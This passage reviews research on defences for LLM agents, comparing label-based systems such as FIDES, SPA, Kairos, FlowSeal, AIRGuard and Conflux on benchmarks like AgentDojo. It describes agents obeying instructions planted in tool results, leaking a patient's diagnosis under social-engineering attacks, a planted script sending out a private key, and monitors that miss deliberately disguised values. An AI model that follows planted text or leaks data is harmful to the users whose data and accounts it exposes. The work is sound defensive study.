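The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack, with 97 user tasks such as making a reservation or transferring money. To test an attack, it plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read. It then checks automatically whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

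Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to test FIDES, the Microsoft system that keeps restricted text out of the planning model's context. They compared it with two simpler planners. The basic planner reads every tool result. The "variable passing" planner hides untrusted results and has no way to look inside them, whereas FIDES can question an isolated model about hidden text or bring the text into its context. All three ran on GPT-4o, with and without policy checks before each tool call. The percentages below are plain averages of the four settings, each of which the researchers ran five times:

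| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| Variable passing | Off | 0 | 46.5% | 43.6% |
| Variable passing | On | 0 | 45.9% | 44.8% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50.0% | 50.2% |

Policy checks stopped every attack, but they halved the number of tasks the basic planner completed. With the same checks, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner. This lead grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model, because o1 was better at working with hidden text. Both models tested are far behind the best of 2026, so current models may lose fewer tasks.

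The policies tested trust and sensitivity together, so the results do not directly separate their effects. One detail suggests that trust is the more important label here. Even with the checks off, the variable passing planner let no attacks through. It hid text based on trust alone, so keeping untrusted text away from the planner was enough to stop the attacks on this benchmark.

With checks on, the basic planner's success rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks and from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks, but went from 70.0% to 73.0% on travel tasks. Many of the travel tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, provided no secret leaked. So where the policy depended mostly on sensitivity, the checks did not lower the success rate, but they also had no leaks to prevent.

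The kind of task also matters. The right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads along the way in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks. When it does, a planner that cannot read untrusted text has to guess or ask the isolated model.

The zeros in the table depend partly on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This ensured that no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company labelling its own inbox has no such guarantee.

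The researchers also reviewed by hand the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful. AgentDojo counted three against FIDES with checks on, all on Slack, and the researchers excluded all three. Across the planners, they excluded cases where the policy had blocked the action, where the policy allowed it, or where the attacker had only altered some text. One action the policy allowed was sending a Slack message without links or confidential content after reading untrusted text. A company worried about false announcements to its staff would count such a message as an attack.

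### SPA: labels on top of a fixed plan

While FIDES lets the model choose its next step after each result, *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tests a system that writes the whole plan before any tool runs. The planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools but never a tool's output. A checker then works out the labels of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if any tool would receive input that is too sensitive or not trusted enough. If a step runs only under some condition, the checker adds the labels of the data in that condition.

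SPA also handles work that continues across several requests. It stores each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description of it. In the researchers' example, the user asks the agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. Tuesday's planner can refer to the stored invoice without reading it, and the account number is still labeled untrusted when the payment tool receives it.

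The researchers ran SPA on AgentDojo with the small model gpt-5.4-nano. They also rewrote all 97 tasks as conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests need earlier results. The averages below give more weight to settings with more attack runs:

| Test | Labels | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
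| Single request | On | 0.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% | 33.7% |

The 0.4% in the single-request test represents four successful attacks in 949 runs, all four in the same banking task. The labels stopped those attacks but also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 51 to 27 out of 97. The 0.2% in the last row includes two runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks even though the checker had rejected the plan.

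In this test, the labels stopped few additional attacks relative to the tasks lost, because the fixed plan had already stopped almost all of them. The attack plants instructions in tool results, and a planner that never reads tool results cannot follow them. Labels matter more when the plan is right but an attacker has supplied one of its values, such as the account number on the invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed attacks through memory.

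The researchers tested the trust and sensitivity labels only together, but they attribute most of the lost tasks to the trust labels. Without labels, about 81% of single-request runs got as far as executing the plan. With labels, about 37% did, and the checker rejected about 53%, typically because untrusted tool output would have gone into a tool that required trusted input.

Two features of SPA make this worse. First, each tool has a single trust floor that applies to all its inputs. If the email tool required trusted input, the sales manager's agent could not quote the anonymous web page even in an email to the right customer. Second, the planner cannot try again after a rejection, whereas FIDES notifies its planner of a blocked call and lets it try another way. SPA rules out retries so that a model cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. The researchers suggest that separate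 limits for each argument and narrowly defined endorsements could recover some of the lost tasks.

Labels interfered much less with memory. When an earlier request had stored what a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without labels and 89.9% with them. Memory also remained mostly useful when the planner saw only descriptions of the stored values. With labels off, letting the planner read the values themselves raised task completion from 62.5% to 65.9% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%.

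An optional mode also hides the descriptions of the installed tools from the planner, because a malicious supplier could put instructions there. The planner invents the tools it needs, and another step matches them to real ones. No attack succeeded in this mode, even without labels, but most failed because the agent never started work. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, so the agent completed only 14.1% of single-request tasks.

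SPA's label checks depend on someone setting the right limits for each tool. A limit that is too strict blocks safe work, and one that is too loose allows an unsafe plan to pass. Girrens and Wang did not test how SPA performs when these limits are wrong.

### Kairos: holding doubtful actions for a second opinion

A system that tracks labels inside an agent needs access to the agent's internal workings, which a company may not have for a commercial product. Kairos, published in October 2026, works without that access. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and a monitor outside the machine detects every file operation and network request, including those made by scripts the agent wrote.

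From there, Hempel and colleagues have to work out the labels afresh for each action. The monitor records the values that the agent received from trusted sources and the material that it read from sensitive ones. Before an action takes effect, the monitor makes three checks:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the action, it refuses.
2. It checks that the values which steer the action, such as a recipient or a command, match something from a trusted source.
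3. It checks whether the action contains material from a sensitive source that the destination may not receive.

If the second and third checks pass, the action goes ahead. If either fails, the monitor holds the action where possible and lets the agent continue as if the action had succeeded. Before anything becomes irreversible, a judge decides whether to release the held actions. The judge can be a person, but in the tests it was GPT-4.1, which saw the user's task, the held actions and the origin of each value. This works like the two-label rule, except that the monitor pauses an action instead of refusing it.

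The delay helps when an action looks innocent at first. In the paper's example, a coding agent is following a setup guide from the web, and one step is to install a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate guides include such a step. The monitor holds the script, the agent continues, and the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the judge then has good reason to discard the script.

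Hempel and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attack cases once per defence. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Detector of injected instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
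| Progent, which has a model write tool rules for each task | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL, which runs a program written from the user's request | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks with Kairos than without a defense, but the difference was about two tasks in 97 and could easily be due to chance. The gain in completed tasks was larger under attack. An undefended agent often drops the user's task to follow the attacker, while Kairos notifies the agent that an action was refused and that the rest of the request still applies. Two other agents showed the same pattern. Kairos cut attack success from 28.3% to 1.3% with Qwen3.6-35B and from 32.3% to 2.4% with Llama-3.3-70B.

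A stricter version removed the judge and refused every action the policy could not approve. Attack success stayed the same within normal variation, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The label checks therefore provided the security, and the judge recovered the other half of the work. Most of the few remaining attacks presumably got past the labels, since these refusals did not stop them. Because both labels stayed in place, the comparison does not show how much the trust and sensitivity labels each contributed.

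The same figures give a rough estimate of how often a person would have to approve actions. Kairos completed about 42 more of every 100 ordinary tasks with its judge than without one. A person replacing the judge would have to approve at least one held action in each of those extra tasks.

Longer tasks were harder. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do as it goes, Kairos cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. It barely changed task completion when there was no attack (51.7%, compared with 53.3% without it), but under attack it lowered completion from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often needed the real result of an action that the monitor was still holding. When the attacker rewrote its text after each failure, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time with Kairos and 52.4% of the time with no defence. In the attacks that got through, the user had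 told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's text in it as authorised.

Matching is a weak way to recover labels. The monitor holds harmless actions when it fails to recognise trusted values, and it lets out any secret it fails to recognise. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise values, so their claims about authorisation do not cover an agent that encodes the earnings draft before sending it. The monitor also cannot distinguish an attacker's value from an identical one from a trusted source.

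The security tests did not use the virtual machine, because AgentDojo's tools exist only inside the benchmark program. The researchers converted each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor and specified which argument of each tool gave the destination. The results therefore support the policy and the judge, but are weaker evidence of how well the monitor recognises the same facts in raw files and web requests.

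### FlowSeal: sensitivity labels on their own

The three AgentDojo studies used attacks that plant instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who talk an agent into revealing information. Its defence, FlowSeal, labels content by sensitivity but not by trust, so any gain comes from its handling of sensitivity.

In a typical scenario, an agent knows a man's psychiatric diagnosis and his former wife tries to get it. The researchers wrote three new attacks. One presents disclosure as joint work on a document, another gets the agent to reveal facts through what it leaves unchanged, and the third splits the request and the disclosure between two channels. They ran each attack three times on 105 scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as the agent, and DeepSeek-R1 judged what had leaked.

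FlowSeal stores each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the recipient is not authorised, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and answers with one word, safe or blocked. The main alternatives put rules about consent into the agent's prompt:

| Defence | Leak rate, joint work | Leak rate, omission | Leak rate, two channels | Ordinary tasks completed |
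|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rules in the prompt | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| Stricter consent rules with identity checks | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| A model that filters outgoing messages | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The stricter prompt leaked more than the simpler one, although it did better against the older attacks it was designed for. Its procedure begins when the agent detects a request for information, and the new attacks do not look like requests. FlowSeal checks the outgoing message whether or not the agent has detected a request. Its leak rate on the joint-work attack also stayed below 2% when the researchers replaced the agent's model with GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini-Flash-2.5.

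Shim and colleagues then removed one part of FlowSeal at a time and repeated the joint-work attack:

| Version | Leak rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of outgoing calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checking model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checking model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

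The "always block" version is close to a pure label rule, under which nothing reaches an unauthorised recipient. It leaked very little but completed no tasks, because the system treated every recipient as unauthorised and the owners ignored requests for permission. The checking model made FlowSeal usable, as the judge did for Kairos, but it also limits the guarantee. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly classifies the text as safe, and they report that it sometimes misses paraphrases.

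The ordinary tasks in these tables never required the agent to share a secret. A separate test used legitimate requests for secrets whose owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal shared the information in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 66.6% for the prompts with consent rules and 85.6% for the message filter. It also asked for consent less often, 0.71 times per run against 0.92 to 1.01 for the others, because the agent often failed to ask when it should have.

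The researchers also ran a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts. The omission attack leaked 34.7% of sensitive items under an earlier defence, in which a model advises on each disclosure, and none under FlowSeal. The test counted only word-for-word leaks, so it would have missed paraphrases, which FlowSeal handles worst.

FlowSeal assumes that someone has registered every sensitive record with the right owner and recipients. It also leaves prompt injection to other tools.

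Shim and colleagues did not compare FlowSeal with FIDES, because FIDES targets prompt injection and did not fit their benchmark. Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as using ordinary software to compare the labels before each call, but Shim and colleagues write that the language model performs these policy checks.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments ran a single trust score and a two-label policy on the same tasks. Earlier tests made only part of this comparison. Karunanidhi's test of trust weights included no secret memories, and Wang and colleagues removed MAP-Graph's permission check without replacing it with a combined score.

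Results from different studies cannot be compared reliably, even when the studies all use AgentDojo, because their baselines differ too much. Without labels, agents completed 84.3% of tasks in the FIDES study and 53.0% in the SPA study. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against the undefended agent in the Kairos study and 0.4% of the time against SPA without labels. The studies used different models, attack texts and numbers of attack cases, and each research team wrote its own policy.

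In all three studies, strict enforcement of labels cut task completion roughly in half: from 84.3% to 41.9% for the basic planner in the FIDES study, from 53.0% to 29.0% for SPA, and from 85.1% to 42.7% for Kairos without its judge. In the explanations given for FIDES and SPA, the main cause is the trust check, which blocks work that depends on outside material.

A single score strict enough to stop the anonymous web page from steering the agent would block the same steps and lose the same tasks, so these lost tasks are no reason to prefer a single score. The two models should differ on items like the earnings draft and the web page, where one label is favourable and the other is not. AgentDojo was not designed to test label policies, and even if some of its tasks contained such items, an average over all tasks could hide the difference.

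A fair test would give one agent the same labelled material under four policies: trust alone, sensitivity alone, both labels used separately, and a single score combining them. To give the score a fair chance, researchers would choose its weights and thresholds on one set of tasks and test them on another. The tasks would need to include internal work with secrets and public replies that quote strangers. The results would need to list separately the cases where the agent followed instructions it should have ignored and the cases where it released data it should have withheld.

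Such a test would also need more tasks. If an agent completes about half of 97 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 97) ≈ 0.10,

or ten percentage points either way. Reducing it to three points would take about 1,070 tasks. Running every policy on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, because researchers could then count the individual tasks on which the policies disagree.

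## What trust and sensitivity labels leave undecided

Even when they are correct, trust and sensitivity labels do not record who may approve an action, why a recipient needs the information, or whether the action can be undone. A company can fill these gaps by adding another attribute to each piece of content, or by putting the missing rule in a reader list (the people who may receive an item) or in the limits for a particular action.

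### Who may approve a release

Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Such a short answer cannot contain hidden instructions, but it still determines whether a confidential document leaves the organisation.

Suppose the sales manager's agent asks a colleague in marketing this question about the earnings draft. The colleague is honest and well informed, so the answer has a trust of 0.9 and passes a floor of 0.5. But only the finance director may approve the release. Raising the floor would not help, because the director's answer might also have a trust of 0.9.

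The colleague can inform the decision but not authorise it. Zhou and Zhang add that a user can authorise some choices in advance, for example by letting the agent follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and separates information the agent reads from permission to act. For example, a setup guide might describe an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint, but this does not authorise the agent to send company reports there. The program keeps one record of how trustworthy the source and the target are, and another of the agent's authority. The authority record includes who granted the permission, which agent holds it, what actions and targets it covers, and when it expires. Only the user's task, a protected policy or explicit consent can create authority,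 and a single step can never have more authority than the whole task.

AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive calls. If the risk is high, it can ask the user, run the call in a sandbox or block it. It does not permit a call that the agent has no authority to make, even if the estimated risk is low.

The researchers tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks through skills and helper files, along with 50 ordinary tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious and 50 ordinary tasks in fields such as finance and law. Each cell gives the result without a defence, then with AIRGuard:

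| Model | AgentTrap: attack success | AgentTrap: ordinary tasks completed | DTAP-150: attack success | DTAP-150: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

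When the policy was only in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt, attack success on DTAP-150 fell from 22% to 17%, and the model completed as many ordinary tasks as before. Enforcement outside the model therefore produced most of the protection and all of the drop in completed tasks. The experiments do not show how much the authority records contributed by themselves. In one case, where the agent had authority only to read, write and respond, AIRGuard refused to run a script that would have hidden a note in a presentation, but the agent then could not finish the presentation.

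Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, take authority from the permissions a company already keeps. Their system records everyone whose content influenced an action. If D is this set of people and P(u) is the set of actions that person u may perform, the agent may perform action a only if

a ∈ P(u) for every u in D.

Suppose the sales manager may change the price list but the marketing colleague may not. Once the colleague's memo has influenced the agent, Conflux stops the agent from changing the list, however reliable the colleague is. Adding a person to D can only reduce what the agent may do, so the order of the agent's steps matters. If the update does not depend on the memo, the agent could update the list before reading the memo.

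The main result is a proof that an action is blocked if anyone who influenced it lacks permission for it. The proof assumes that every action passes through the check, that the software applies the rule correctly, and that the action that runs is the one it checked under current permissions. The set D of everyone who influenced the action must also be known, non-empty and complete. Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. For example, an attacker who controls a gateway can influence the result by delivering one trusted person's message and withholding another's. The records then list only the author of the delivered message, not the attacker.

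The proof does not cover the release of the earnings draft, because Conflux handles messages through separate rules on visibility and consent. If the permission rule also applied to messages, the engine would block the sales manager's reply to the customer unless someone made an exception, because the customer's question influences the reply and the customer has no permission to send email for the company.

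Imprecise records also block legitimate work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of filling D in 351 symbolic cases, of which 208 had a safe way to complete the task and 48 were vulnerable to an attack:

| People counted in D | Safe tasks completed | Vulnerable cases that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the content | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
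| Only authenticated contributors | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

This comparison used no language model, and in the researchers' runs with actual agents, the agents only read data. How much access control would hinder live tasks that change something is therefore unknown.

If a company treated authority as an attribute of content, it would have to list the decisions that each source may make. With 50 sources and 20 kinds of decision, the list would have 1,000 entries. A limit on the action needs only one rule per decision, such as "the finance director must approve the release of unpublished earnings". This is better for the few decisions that have a named approver, as long as the engine verifies the approver's identity. Conflux suits actions for which the company already maintains permissions, because it adds no new settings.

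### Why a recipient needs the information

A patient's doctor may see the diagnosis but doesn't need the patient's bank details. The patient's employer needs the bank details to pay a salary but may not see the diagnosis. Sensitivity ceilings cannot express both rules, because the doctor's ceiling would require the bank details to be rated more sensitive than the diagnosis, and the employer's would require the diagnosis to be rated more sensitive than the bank details. A single trust score cannot separate the earnings draft from the web page for the same reason.

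Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, explains such cases by the setting in which people share information. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that people should collect and share information in ways that suit the context and follow its norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical visit, where it is appropriate for patients to discuss their physical condition but not their salary. Nissenbaum (2007) points out that law and medicine already have confidentiality rules of this kind.

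The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters, which *Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies to document searches by language models. A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the setting:

| Parameter | Diagnosis sent to the doctor | Diagnosis sent to the employer | Nearest part of the two-label model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person the information is about | The patient | The patient | None |
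| Sender | The patient's agent | The patient's agent | None |
| Recipient | The doctor | The employer | The sensitivity ceiling |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | The sensitivity label, which gives only a level |
| Conditions of the transfer | In confidence, for treatment | To explain an absence | None |

A reader list that includes the doctor and omits the employer is enough for this example. It does not help when the same person should receive information for one purpose but not for another. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which a company may need to arrange a delivery but not to answer a product question. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) has a separate category for people who could properly receive the information in another setting but not the present one. A doctor who also sits on the board of the patient's employer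 would fall into this category when acting as a board member, but a reader list would admit the doctor in both roles.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested how well agents follow such norms. It used 936 office tasks in which an agent works with sensitive details in email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a background check in its message to the hiring manager. The researchers had a language model judge each detail from three attitudes to privacy, from strict to relaxed, and marked a detail as protected only if all three agreed that sharing it would be wrong. They also checked the rules against privacy laws.

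The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and agent software. The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. These two combinations each completed at least 97% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, so the agent software also affected the leak rate.

These rates do not show how often agents leak in ordinary use. The researchers wrote instructions that encourage oversharing, such as a request for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. The agents also never saw the rules the researchers used to judge them.

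On average, agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of US social security numbers and 17.1% of credit-card details. They were better at protecting information that is sensitive almost everywhere. Sensitivity labels could have the same weakness, because a company would probably rate someone's travel booking as low-sensitivity.

Leaks also tended to recur in the same tasks. With Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, 46.0% of tasks leaked at least once in five runs. If every task had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking on each run, about 86% would have. A company that finds a leaking task could therefore prevent many repeats by fixing that task.

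Reader lists could express every rule in this test, because each task comes with a list of people who must not receive each protected detail. But somebody has to write a new list for each task. This is manageable in a fixed workflow, since a company can allow its delivery process, but not its support process, to read addresses.

The alternative is to attach permitted purposes to the content, such as "delivery only", and compare them with the purpose of the task. These permitted purposes stay with the content when it moves into shared memory, which is an advantage. The comparison requires a reliable statement of the task's purpose. If the agent supplies that statement, a prompt injection can change it, so it should come from the workflow the user started. An open-ended assistant has no fixed workflow, so software would have to guess the purpose from the request.

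Contextual integrity still requires someone to decide what is appropriate. *Privacy Conductor* notes that an early computer version of the theory took norms from legislation as input, and that later researchers surveyed people about what they considered acceptable.

### Whether anyone can undo the action

A user can delete a bad draft that hostile text made an agent write, but may be unable to recover a payment the agent sent to the attacker. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always remove text from an agent's context, but can only partly reverse what the agent has done outside it.

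Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

| Class | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Only with human help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
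| R4 | No | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has recorded the earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even a saved copy may not be enough. In all eight tests where someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the whole file from the copy erased the later work.

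The class depends on the details of the call as well as on the tool. One editing tool might change a private draft or a public web page. *POLAR* (2026) replaces fixed classes with a graded reversibility score for each call. Either approach could set the trust floor for an action without adding a label to the content. The rule in *SoK* that compares trust with risk works this way. If T is trust in the agent's information and plan, and R is the potential damage of the action, the action may proceed when

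T / R ≥ θ, which is the same as T ≥ θR.

The right-hand side is the minimum trust required, which rises with the damage. With θ = 1.2, a risk of 0.25 gives a minimum of 0.30, and a risk of 0.75 gives a minimum of 0.90. *SoK* uses two values of θ, so the system can ask the user about actions whose trust falls between the two minimums.

A sensitivity ceiling is still necessary when the trust floor is high. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. The sales manager's instruction authorises the agent to email the customer, but not to include the earnings draft.

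Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. Once an agent had read data, the rules treated any outgoing call as irreversible unless its destination was on an approved list. The rules would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular call, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. They caught the 11 extra attacks because they treated a web request as a possible way to send data out. Both approaches required almost the same number of approvals in 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 and 1,895), so classifying calls more finely did not reduce interruptions.

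Some limits depend on earlier actions. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one item. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Retrying a purchase after its confirmation is lost can cause the same mistake. A system can prevent both errors by keeping a shared count of purchases, but not by labelling content.

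### The case for stopping at two labels

Each new label requires a value for every item and a limit for every action. For 1,000 items and 50 actions, two labels require 2,000 values and 100 limits, while five labels require 5,000 values and 250 limits. If each limit had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of an action's limits were right would be 96% with two labels and 90% with five.

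No study seems to have directly measured how errors grow with the number of settings. The nearest evidence comes from Waghmare and Sufi's check of their own classes, in which a reviewer rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft class for only 75. The reviewer was one of the two researchers and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so this result doesn't measure accuracy. It does show that the ratings depend heavily on definitions. For example, the reviewer had to decide whether a change that also sends someone a notification counts as a disclosure.

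If an action must pass every test, adding a test for another attribute cannot by itself cause a leak, because it can only refuse more actions. A wrong value for that attribute can stop the agent from completing legitimate tasks. The security risk is that a company might rely on the new test and relax the tests for trust and sensitivity.

More attributes also make label creep worse. If 5% of items are untrusted and 5% are secret, a context has about a 13% chance of still being unrestricted after 20 items. Adding a third restriction that independently affects 5% of items lowers that chance to about 5%.

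Restrictions can also get lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system turns this policy into a credential that records only that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would still deliver any text to anyone. Each further attribute adds a restriction that every system in the chain has to preserve.

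Existing proofs, such as those for FIDES and LLMbda, are another argument for using only two labels. The labels in these systems have a simple order and a fixed rule for combining them. Adding attributes does not rule out proofs. Sets of permitted purposes can be combined like reader lists, by keeping only what all the inputs share, and Conflux's proof works with sets of people. But a proof about purposes would have to assume that the system had identified each purpose correctly, which is harder to verify than the sender of an email.

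A third attribute on content is therefore easiest to justify when the same item may go to the same recipient for one purpose but not another, and the item moves between workflows. The postal address meets both conditions if the delivery and support processes share a memory. The earnings release and the irreversible payment do not, because a company can handle each with a rule for that action.
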